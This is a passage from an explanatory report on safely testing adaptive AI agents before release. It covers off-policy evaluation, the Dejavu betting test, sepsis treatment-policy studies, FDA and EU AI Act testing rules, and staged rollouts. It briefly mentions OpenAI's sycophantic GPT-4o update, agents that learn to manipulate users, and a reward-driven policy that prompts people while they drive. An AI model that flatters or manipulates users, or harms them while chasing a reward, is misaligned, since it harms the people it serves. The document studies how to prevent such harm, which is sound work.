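The last term is hard to make small. With a candidate that prompts 55 percent of the time, the largest possible weight is 1.1¹⁶⁸, about 9 million. Even if nobody could have a cost above 1, reducing this term to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would take records from more than 700 million people. Thomas and his co-authors therefore developed an inequality specifically for weighted results. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes an approximation that needs fewer records. It resamples them and fits a model to each sample. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to calculate confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic records.

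In a second paper that year, on high-confidence policy improvement, the same three researchers proposed an algorithm that deploys a candidate policy only if the bound exceeds a threshold. The guarantee covers a single test on an amount of data fixed in advance, so the chance of at least one unsafe release rises as the operator runs more tests.

Seldonian algorithms extended the rule to harms other than low reward. The algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses part of the records to choose a candidate, favouring one likely to pass the test on the rest. The strength of the guarantee depends on the statistics used. Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact bound. Student's t-test usually needs less data but assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues therefore call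 algorithms that rely on this assumption quasi-Seldonian.

In simulation, the insulin algorithm could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Each record covered a single day, so the weights were never multiplied over months. The researchers describe the work as a proof of principle, and Stanford News (2019) reported that they weren't ready to try the algorithm on real people.

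Another approach changes the baseline only where there are enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) counts how often each action occurs in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It shifts the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action looks best. For example, if the app has sent only four prompts to tired people in the rain, the new policy sends prompts in that situation as often as the old one did.

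The accompanying theorem bounds, with high probability, how much worse the new policy can be than the baseline. A higher threshold makes the new policy safer but permits fewer improvements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10, which the theorem doesn't require but which seemed the best compromise in experiments. Thomas and colleagues object that methods that only guard against a drop in reward can't prevent a harm that increases with the reward. For example, if an app is rewarded for getting people to walk more, these methods would count a policy that does so by prompting them while they drive as an improvement.

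### Dejavu's test

*Dejavu*, the method that Tangri and Calliess propose, combines training in a simulator with a test on real records. It runs as follows:

1. The baseline keeps serving real users, and the system records what happens.
2. The developer trains a candidate in the simulator without using those records, then freezes it.
3. The test calculates a weighted cost for each record and, from these, an upper bound on the candidate's real expected cost.
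4. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate replaces the baseline. If not, the system collects more records, up to a maximum, and tries again.

The bound comes from an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let Y be the weighted cost of a record, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the limit on the same scale. After each record, the gambler's money K becomes

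$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

where λ, the size of the bet, can depend only on earlier records. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, no betting strategy makes money on average. By a theorem that Ville published in 1939, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the candidate passes once the gambler has 20 units.

Ville's theorem limits the chance that an unsafe candidate ever passes, however many times the operator checks the data. This makes the test anytime-valid, meaning the operator can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. If someone instead repeats an ordinary 5 percent test every week until the candidate passes, an unsafe candidate has much more than a 5 percent chance of passing eventually.

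The simplest case is testing the baseline on its own records, where every weight is 1. Suppose at most 5 percent of people may receive a prompt while driving. At the largest bet Dejavu allows, the gambler's money grows by 2.6 percent for each person who receives no prompt while driving and halves for each person who receives one. The baseline passes after 116 records in a row without such a prompt, and each record with one raises the number of records without one that it needs by about 27.

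### The cap on the weights

The test requires a known upper limit on the value of a record, so Dejavu caps each cumulative weight at a chosen maximum. Capping the weight of a record that contains harm lowers the estimated harm, which makes the test more lenient. The guarantee therefore assumes that no weight exceeds the maximum.

Tangri and Calliess provide a way to check this assumption. The average weight is 1 without a cap, so the average after capping, which they call the retained mass, shows how much weight the cap has removed. They set the cap at about 2.7. If the app's candidate policy prompts 55 percent of the time, the retained mass falls to about 0.76 by decision 168. The test could then miss up to 24 percentage points of risk at that decision, far more than a 5 percent limit allows.

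Capping each decision's weight separately would be worse. With a cap of 1, the expected result could never exceed the baseline's own level of harm, so the test couldn't detect any harm the candidate adds.

A candidate that differs very little from the old policy avoids the problem. If it raises the chance of a prompt from 50 to 55 percent at only ten of the 168 decisions, its largest possible weight is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which is below the cap, so the guarantee applies in full.

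Even this modest candidate needs a lot of data. Their formula for the minimum expected number of records includes the term

$$2\ln\frac1\alpha\times\frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

where s is the gap between the limit and the candidate's true cost, and Γ is the gap between the limit and the largest cost a record could show. For the average guarantee, one person could in theory receive 168 driving prompts, so Γ is about 456. If the true average is 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, the test needs records from more than 27,000 people on average.

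The per-person guarantee takes less data to test. Only the first driving prompt counts, so no record can have a cost above 2.7. If 3 percent of people are affected and the limit is 5 percent, the test needs at least about 800 people, which is still far more than the 75 participants in ADAPT.

### One failure budget for every update

An operator who updates the app every month runs many tests. If each had a 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe policy, 20 tests could use up the entire 100 percent. Dejavu instead sets one lifetime budget and gives each test a shrinking share. In the simplest version, the shares are

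$$\frac12,\ \frac16,\ \frac1{12},\ \frac1{20},\ \dots$$

which never add up to more than 1. With a budget of 5 percent, the first test may fail with probability 2.5 percent and the tenth with probability 0.045 percent. The gambler then needs 40 units in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth. Because money grows by multiplication, the tenth test takes only about twice as much data as the first.

Dejavu saves data in two further ways. When a candidate fails, the next can be tested on the same records, provided the developer didn't use the records or the result to choose it. This is safe because Dejavu fixes each test's share of the budget before collecting the records. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the next round of testing. If the promoted policy is safe, no failure has used up that share, so it is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed,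 and that failure is already included in the proof.

The resulting theorem covers an unlimited sequence of updates. The probability that any deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is at most the lifetime budget plus the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. This is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each update. Like the single test, it doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator.

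The scheme suits a single policy that many people share. Because ADAPT has separate weekly policies, only one week of one person's records would be available to test each new policy.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. A running robot incurs a cost when it exceeds 3.21 metres per second, a navigating robot when it enters a hazard, and an agent crossing a small frozen lake when it steps on ice. No people took part, and the "real" environment was a simulator with different settings. The researchers deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. On the lake, for example, moves succeeded half the time in training but only 30 to 40 percent of the time in the test environment.

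They ran each method 20 times per task with a total failure budget of 10 percent.

| Method | Where the candidate learns | Test before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Yes | Within its failure budget; most reward among the safe methods |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Real environment | Yes | Safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Several simulators | No | Safe after tuning for each task; less reward than Dejavu |
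| Constrained policy optimisation | Real environment | No | Most reward, but often unsafe |

The experiments support the method but can't confirm the 10 percent figure precisely. Even if none of 20 runs deployed an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent. Dejavu also differs from high-confidence policy improvement in how it trains candidates as well as how it tests them. Dejavu used about 4 million simulated steps, while the other method trained each candidate on 64 real episodes, so Dejavu's advantage may come largely from better candidates rather than a better test.

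The more serious problem is that the cap took effect. The guarantee requires the retained mass to be exactly 1, but it averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.98 on the lake. If the running robot's figure had been 0.80 at every step, the test could have missed a cost of up to 20, four times the limit of 5. The runs were still safe in the experiments, but the theorem did not guarantee that.

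Dejavu also used a lot of data, averaging 9.6 million real steps for the running robot and 0.8 million for the lake. At 168 decisions per person, that many steps would take about 57,000 and 4,800 people, respectively, using the app for 12 weeks. The researchers name data efficiency as the method's main limitation.

### When the records come from people

The theorem requires a safe baseline policy. For a new app, the only one available may be to send nothing, which produces no records of how people react to prompts. The baseline has to take each of the candidate's actions at least occasionally, so somebody must first establish that random prompting is safe.

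The test also requires the exact probability of every recorded action. An app can log these probabilities, but a doctor or teacher can't report the probability that they would have chosen differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that baseline bootstrapping can work with estimated probabilities when there are a finite number of situations. Importance weights are more sensitive to estimation errors because the errors multiply. If each estimate makes the weight 2 percent too small, the weight after 168 decisions is too small by a factor of nearly 30.

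Developers could easily break the rule that keeps the candidate separate from the test records, because the records used to build the user simulator may be the only ones available. If they train the candidate on a simulator fitted to the test records, the candidate can exploit chance patterns in those records, and the test will overestimate its performance. They therefore have to set some people's records aside for testing before building the simulator. With 28 usable participants, as in ADAPT's earlier trial, neither half would be large enough.

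Independence between users' records is plausible for strangers using a health app, but not for pupils in one classroom or friends who share videos. If 1,000 pupils in 40 classes reacted exactly as their classmates did, the test would have only 40 independent records. On a social platform, a new policy can also change what one user posts and therefore what another sees, and records from the old policy don't include that effect.

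People's behaviour must also stay the same. Records from a mild spring may be of little use for judging prompts in a heatwave. A lifetime guarantee holds only if behaviour stays the same for as long as the system runs. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems change over time, but they leave this problem to future work.

The test bounds an average, which can hide serious harm to a few people. A developer can also test the average harm within each listed group or count the people who are ever harmed, but each added limit requires enough records and its own share of the allowed failure probability.

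### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

In medicine, researchers evaluate policies on records without known action probabilities. One example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 percent of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital, and specialists still debate the right balance between the two treatments.

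In 2018, a team at Imperial College London and other institutions introduced the AI Clinician, which learned treatment recommendations from intensive-care records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues later described the system in more detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They had estimated its value with weighted importance sampling. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites a potential reduction in mortality from around 13 percent to around 5 percent.

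*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explained why such estimates are unreliable. Several of the researchers, including Komorowski, had also worked on the AI Clinician. They studied policies for treating 19,275 patients, which chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The policies recommended a single combination each time, so a patient's record counted only if the doctors' doses had matched every recommendation. An average stay had 13 decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, and the test sets contained only about 3,900 patients.

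The learned policies tended to give very little treatment to the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many still die, so treatment is associated with death in the records. The records included almost no untreated patients who were equally sick for comparison. The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the training with a different random grouping of patients into 100 types, the new policy matched the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

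They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' own, with random treatment and with no treatment, using 50 random splits of the data. Survival scored +100 and death −100, discounted over the length of the stay. Estimates from ordinary importance sampling varied by many orders of magnitude more than this range. A model fitted to the records greatly overestimated how well patients would do, and its values for the learned policy implied no deaths. A weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors' policy, but that advantage disappeared when they removed the model from the calculation. The typical estimates for all four policies were fairly close, so the method couldn't clearly distinguish a promising policy from never treating anyone.

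*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains how a policy of never treating critical patients can score well. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from such patients, so the patients' records get weights near zero. Most of the deaths are in those records, so they barely count in the estimate. The app's 70 percent candidate looks safe for a similar reason.

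### Larger studies since 2018

The OVISS study, published in JAMA, addressed a narrower question more carefully. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to add the drug vasopressin to standard treatment. They then tested the rule on records from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of those patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 percent.

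The rule's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 52. A separate analysis, adjusted for recorded differences between patients, found that treatment matching the rule was associated with 19 percent lower odds of death in hospital. Testing in other hospitals makes it less likely that the rule only reflects practices specific to the original hospitals.

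Several results weaken the case:

- Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who did receive it, doctors started it in the recommended hour only 14 percent of the time.
- In 628 held-back patients from the original hospitals, the confidence interval for the difference in reward ran from −48 to 129.
- The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data into two-hour periods or gave every part of the reward equal weight.
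- An unrecorded factor that raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46 percent could fully explain the association with mortality.

Severity of illness is an obvious possibility for such a factor. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded measures of it but had no data on the source of infection or how quickly doctors treated it. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that survival depended mainly on how sick patients were when they started vasopressin, not on the exact timing. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of the drug found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Given this evidence, the researchers are right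 to want randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

A larger data set doesn't necessarily help. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each. Doctors chose some treatments 35 times as often as others, and importance weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 94 patients. So Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead, which trains a model to predict the future reward of following a given policy. This method can use every record, but its estimates are only as accurate as the model's predictions.

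The policy had a highly significant advantage over doctors under one version of the reward (p = 0.0002). This result seemed very robust to unrecorded factors, scoring 18.37 on the sensitivity measure used in OVISS, compared with 1.46 for OVISS. But the reward depended on how disabled patients were three months later, which mostly reflected how sick they had been on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome and early deterioration predicted by each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell by three quarters and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, and the data come from one Korean registry. Still, the result shows that a standard check for hidden causes can miss a bias in the reward.

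Even a perfect estimate of how well these policies perform would assume that doctors carry out every recommendation. In practice, doctors may ignore the advice, follow it selectively or change how they reason about the patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) concludes that tests on old records may therefore miss part of the effect of AI advice on patients.

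### Checking the estimate before trusting it

The activity app has an advantage over the hospital studies because it can randomise its prompts and log the exact probabilities. Its developer can still use some of the checks from those studies.

One check is to run the evaluation on policies whose results are already known or obviously bad, as Gottesman and colleagues did with random treatment and no treatment. For the app, an obviously bad policy might send a prompt at every decision. If the estimated strain under that policy is close to zero, the weighting is masking the harm, and a low estimate for the candidate policy is not evidence that it is safe.

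The developer can also check the effective sample size. Rhee rejected importance weighting because the effective size was 48 times smaller than a threshold, which puts the threshold at about 10 percent of the records. The app's 55 percent candidate would pass, with an effective size of 19 percent of the records, and the 60 percent candidate would fail, with 0.14 percent. The developer can calculate these figures from the two policies before seeing any outcomes, and redesign a candidate that they could never test on the available records.

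## Obtaining permission to test on people

Even after a candidate policy passes a test on old records, some agents need approval from an ethics board or a public authority before the developer can try the policy on people, while others can be tried the same day. Whether approval is needed often depends less on how much harm the agent could do than on what the developer says it is for and who is paying for the study.

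### Medical studies in the United States

Researchers testing a health app usually need approval from an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. The board checks that the study keeps risks as low as sound research allows, that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that participants give informed consent. It has no standard numerical limit on harm, so if the activity app's operator proposes a limit of 0.5 driving prompts per person, the board has to judge whether that is acceptable.

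Consent is difficult when an agent keeps learning. Each ADAPT participant's policy will change weekly, so nobody can say at enrolment what it will be in month six. The consent form can only give rules for what the agent may and may not do, such as a limit of one prompt a day, and a shield reliably enforces those rules.

Riskier trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of clinicians and statisticians independent of the research team. The board examines participants' results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. An ethics board, by contrast, has to make its first decision before anyone has used the new policy.

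The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the agent if it is a medical device. It generally doesn't regulate apps that only encourage healthy people to walk, but it may regulate the same app if the developer claims that it treats heart disease. The FDA must approve a device study that poses a significant risk to participants. For other device studies, the ethics board's approval is usually enough.

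### When a regulator accepts a computer model

Device makers can include simulation results in their applications. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how to show that a model is credible. Its recommendations center on the context of use, which is the question the model is used to answer and the role of that answer in a decision. The evidence should be stronger when the decision depends heavily on the model or when a mistake could seriously hurt someone. In a commentary on the draft with the same title, Lenz (2022) reports the FDA's complaint that applicants often fail to explain why their model is credible for its context of use.

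The FDA's guidance covers models built from physics, biological mechanisms or other first principles. It doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. This excludes a language model playing a patient. A simulator like ADAPT's probably wouldn't qualify either, because its weights come from fitting past responses. Developers of user simulators therefore can't rely on this guidance for an agreed standard.

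Teams can still apply the idea of a context of use, which means that the evidence a simulator needs depends on what it is used for. A simulator that helps a team choose between two candidates needs much less evidence than one meant to prove that strain stays below 0.5 per person.

### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

The best-known simulator accepted by a regulator is UVA/Padova, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. Developers use it to test the artificial pancreas, a system for people with type 1 diabetes that measures glucose with a sensor, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it with a pump. In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of the dosing algorithm, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* recounts.

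The simulator's equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body and how the stomach and gut process a meal. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which tests a controller trained by reinforcement learning, divides the simulator into four parts: the patient, the sensor with its errors, the controller and the pump. This division lets a developer test how a good algorithm responds to an inaccurate glucose reading.

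The simulator includes 300 simulated patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of parameters drawn from a joint distribution, according to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, so characteristics that tend to occur together in real patients also occur together in simulated ones. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds, and developers can try combinations of meals and doses that would be too dangerous to try on a person.

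The FDA accepted the simulator only for testing before human trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. An algorithm that did well in the simulator still had to go through trials on people before anyone could sell it because, as *Diabetes Technology* explains, good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. The simulator can, however, show that an algorithm is unstable or rule out a poor design.

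Real patients' sensitivity to insulin varies during the day, and their glucose often rises around dawn. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions left out both effects, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. An algorithm could have passed every simulated test and still given the wrong dose each morning. The S2017 version added both effects. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients*, which used an earlier commercial version, warns that leaving them out can make simulations of several meals less meaningful.

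Simulators of behaviour lack several features that made UVA/Padova useful.

| | UVA/Padova | A simulator for an activity app |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the response | Equations for known processes in the body | Weights fitted to past behaviour |
| Main outcome | Glucose, which a sensor can measure | Steps, plus feelings estimated from surveys |
| Simulated people | 300, covering three age groups | In ADAPT, 75 drawn from 28 fitted models |
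| Harm | Low blood sugar, which the equations predict | Strain, which someone has to add |
| Response to a new policy | The body's response to insulin stays much the same | People may learn the app's habits and adapt |

The first difference matters most. An equation for how insulin lowers glucose can estimate the effect of a dose that nobody in the records received, although the estimate may be wrong at the extremes. Weights fitted to days with one prompt can't do the same for a second prompt, as with simulators A and B. UVA/Padova also avoids some of the hardest questions about behaviour, such as whether somebody skips lunch, because the person running the test chooses the meals.

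Walking prompts are also not tested on animals before they are tested on people. The UVA/Padova simulator replaced animal trials that came before human trials. A user simulator offered as a replacement for testing walking prompts would have to replace a human trial, which UVA/Padova never did.

### Approving changes in advance

An agent that keeps learning may soon differ from the version a regulator reviewed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a partial solution for AI devices, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device. In an earlier version of the guidance, described in Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan included the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

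Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Some changes still require a new application.

If the activity app were a medical device, its plan might allow monthly changes to the timing of prompts but keep the limit of one prompt a day. The plan could require every new policy to pass a test on real records, with one lifetime limit on the total probability of failure across all the tests. The FDA would then be approving a procedure for updating the policy, so Dejavu's guarantee for a sequence of updates would be more relevant than a guarantee for one frozen policy. Such a plan would work for one policy that thousands of people share, but not for ADAPT's weekly personal policies.

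### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets conditions for testing "high-risk" AI systems in the real world before release. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use. The list includes education, so a tutoring agent that assesses pupils and steers their learning can qualify. Fitness coaching, general conversation and film recommendations aren't on the list. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices.

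Article 60 requires the developer to:

- submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain its approval
- register the test and obtain participants' informed consent
- appoint qualified people to oversee it
- protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability
- finish within six months, or notify the authority and explain why the test needs up to six more
- make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions.

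A nine-month trial like ADAPT would need the extension. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer has approval, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Approval therefore doesn't prove that an official has examined the evidence. Outsiders can't easily examine it because only the authorities and the European Commission can see the registered information, unless the developer agrees to publish it.

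The reversibility condition applies to the system's output, but output can cause harm even if the user can disregard it. A driver can disregard a prompt only after looking at the phone. Ignoring a chat assistant's later replies doesn't undo a belief that earlier ones strengthened.

Article 61 lists what participants must know before they consent, including the test's purpose, its duration, any possible inconvenience and their right to leave at any time without giving a reason. The list doesn't name injury, but the developer should explain the risk of strain too. Participants who leave can have their personal data deleted. This important protection can bias the results, because people the agent has harmed may be the most likely to leave. The developer should at least keep an anonymous count of withdrawals.

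Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. They must also reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. These duties work best for sudden events such as a crash. Dependence on a chatbot develops gradually, so the developer may never recognise it as an incident.

### What changed in 2026

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

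Until the Act's main duties take effect, the developer of a tutoring agent has to meet Article 60's conditions to test it before release, but could release it without meeting those duties. The rules that define high-risk systems are also postponed, so it's unclear how firmly authorities can enforce the testing conditions before then.

The same law, published in its final form by the European Union on 24 July 2026, extended Article 60 to more regulated products and moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a separate regime. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. A new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in such products. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, and participants must still give consent. The new article omits the reversibility condition, perhaps because a robot arm can cause irreversible injuries.

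### Products that need no approval

Most recommenders, fitness apps and chat assistants need no permission before they reach the public. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update based on its own tests. In the United States, federal rules on ethics boards mainly cover research that the government funds or the FDA regulates. They usually don't apply to a company that compares two recommenders on its own customers.

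The Digital Services Act places an additional duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks, including risks to users' wellbeing, every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Replacing a simple ranking system with an agent trained to keep people watching could well count as introducing such a function. But the platform carries out the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for approval. Under the EU's Omnibus, examination of AI built into such platforms starts with these assessments and the platform's safeguards and audits. The EU's AI Office can still investigate after release.

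Lawmakers can also ban harmful products without requiring approval for the rest. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is a technique's objective or only its effect, so it seems to cover an agent that learned to manipulate by accident. But the technique must also be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive, so a developer could argue that accidental manipulation doesn't count.

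From 2 December 2026, a further ban applies to systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. It can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer hasn't added adequate safeguards. Developers therefore need evidence that their safeguards work, even though nobody reviews that evidence before release.

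In 2026, China introduced rules specifically for human-like interaction services, a description that fits companion chatbots. The rules focus on the kind of interaction a product offers, whereas the FDA's authority depends on whether the product has a medical purpose.

### An evidence file for the activity app

Suppose the operator of the invented activity app asks an ethics board for permission to try a candidate policy. A shield limits the app to one prompt a day and blocks prompts when the phone's sensor reads "driving". The numbers in the file are also invented.

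| Claim | Support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The app follows both shield rules | Analysis of its code | Proof |
| The sensor misses fewer than 1% of driving moments | No misses in 300 independent checks | Measurement |
| A tenth of decisions fall while people are driving | A separate record of journeys | Measurement |
| People receive at most 0.168 driving prompts on average | 168 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Proof that depends on both measurements |
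| One prompt a day causes at most 0.24 strains per person | 10,000 earlier days with one prompt | Measurement |
| A policy that exceeds the cost limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test | Theorem, logged probabilities and baseline records | Proof that depends on the records |
| The candidate meets the limits in several simulators | Simulated trials | Measurement of simulated people |
| New participants will respond like earlier ones | Comparison of their age, health and work | Judgement |
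| The file covers the harms that matter | Review by clinicians and patients | Judgement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Discussion by the board | Judgement |

The fourth claim is calculated from two measurements, so it can fail if either is wrong. If each measurement has 95 percent confidence, the operator can claim only that confidence in both is at least 90 percent. To claim 95 percent overall, the operator could use 97.5 percent for each. The sensor would then need 368 checks without a miss instead of 300.

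People who drive a lot can also exceed the limit even when the average user doesn't. If half of a delivery driver's 168 decisions fall while driving, a 1 percent miss rate allows 0.84 driving prompts, which is over the limit of 0.5. To show that delivery drivers are within the limit, the operator would need about 500 checks without a miss, carried out in the vehicles they use. Otherwise, the trial should exclude them. The file also has too little evidence for the per-person guarantee, which would take about 980 checks without a miss even for people who drive a tenth of the time.

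The board could reasonably accept every proof in the file and still refuse permission. A cardiologist on the board might notice that nothing prevents the app from sending someone with a heart condition for a walk in a heatwave. The operator could add a rule that blocks prompts above a certain temperature and prove that the app follows it if the weather data are correct, but someone would still have to judge what that temperature should be.

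## Exposing the first users in stages

A developer with permission to test a policy on people can release it to a few of them first, check the results, and then decide whether to include more. This is safer than releasing it to everyone at once because a harmful policy would hurt fewer people before the developer found out.

For health apps, Ghosh and colleagues recommend feeding artificial data through the complete system, then letting a small group use it under supervision, and only then starting the full trial. An operator with many users can add another stage before general release by giving the policy to a small, randomly chosen share of them. For the invented activity app, the plan might look like this:

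| Stage | Users | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and volunteers | 10 people for 2 weeks | The app follows every shield rule and logs every decision | It breaks a shield rule |
| Supervised pilot | 60 people for 12 weeks | Nobody receives a prompt while driving | Three people do, or a prompt leads to a serious injury |
| Random share | 3,000 people for 12 weeks | Strains and driving prompts stay within their limits | Serious injuries are more common than under the baseline |
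| Wider release | Everyone else, in steps | Each step meets the same limits | The same |

Staff can find software faults, but they know how the app works and may be healthier than its users, so their results are poor evidence about harm. The pilot also needs a separate record of journeys to show who was driving. Choosing the 3,000 users at random makes them comparable with people who still have the baseline policy, whereas volunteers might be fitter or more motivated.

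The developer should set the criteria before each stage, and shouldn't wait for statistical proof of harm before stopping. The app's limit allows 5 percent of people to receive a driving prompt. In a pilot of 60, at least seven people would have to receive one to prove, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy exceeds this limit. With a policy that affects 10 percent of people, that would happen only 39 percent of the time. Stopping once three people have received a driving prompt would catch that policy about 95 percent of the time, and would stop a policy that affects 1 percent of people only about 2 percent of the time.

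If one or two people receive a driving prompt, the developer can extend the pilot. Checking the results repeatedly then requires a stricter test, such as the betting test in Dejavu.

A stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day and only realized two days later that something was wrong.

### What a stage without harm proves

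If a policy harms a share p of users, the chance that n independent users all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives the limit for all users and for a group that makes up 2 percent of them, such as people with a particular heart condition.

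| Users, none harmed | Upper limit for all users | Expected members of the 2% group | Upper limit for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 0.6 | None |
| 300 | 1% | 6 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 5% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A pilot of 28 people will more often than not include nobody from the group. To show that at most 0.1 percent of the group come to harm, the developer needs to include 3,000 of its members, which takes about 150,000 users if they are recruited without selecting for the group. If the developer can identify members, recruiting them directly is much quicker. That isn't possible for a group nobody has thought of, or one that is hard to recognise, such as the "gameable" users of a chat assistant.

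The rule also helps a developer decide how quickly to expand. After a stage of n users without harm, the true rate could still be about 3/n, so the policy could harm about 3k people in a next stage k times as large. Going straight from 28 users to 3,000 could harm about 300 people. Doubling the number each time lowers that to about six per stage, but it takes seven more stages to pass 3,000, which is more than a year and a half at 12 weeks each.

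A developer can't rule out very rare harm before wide release. Suppose the policy seriously injures one user in 10,000. A stage of 3,000 users has a 74 percent chance of passing without an injury, yet the same policy would injure about 100 of a million users. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 users without an injury. By then the developer has already released the policy widely and exposed those users to the risk.

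These figures assume that the developer hears about every injury. If users report only one in ten, the upper limit for 3,000 users rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The figures also apply only to the period observed, so a week of app use by 3,000 people provides little evidence about dependence after six months.

Some harms also happen without the agent, which makes them harder to attribute. Suppose three in every 1,000 heart patients have a heart attack during any 12 weeks, and the app doubles that risk. About 18 of 3,000 patients with the new policy would have a heart attack, compared with about nine of 3,000 without it. Even if the app were harmless, chance would produce a difference at least that unfavorable to it about 6 percent of the time. A developer could therefore run the whole stage and still not know whether the app was causing heart attacks.

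### How Oralytics learned from its first users

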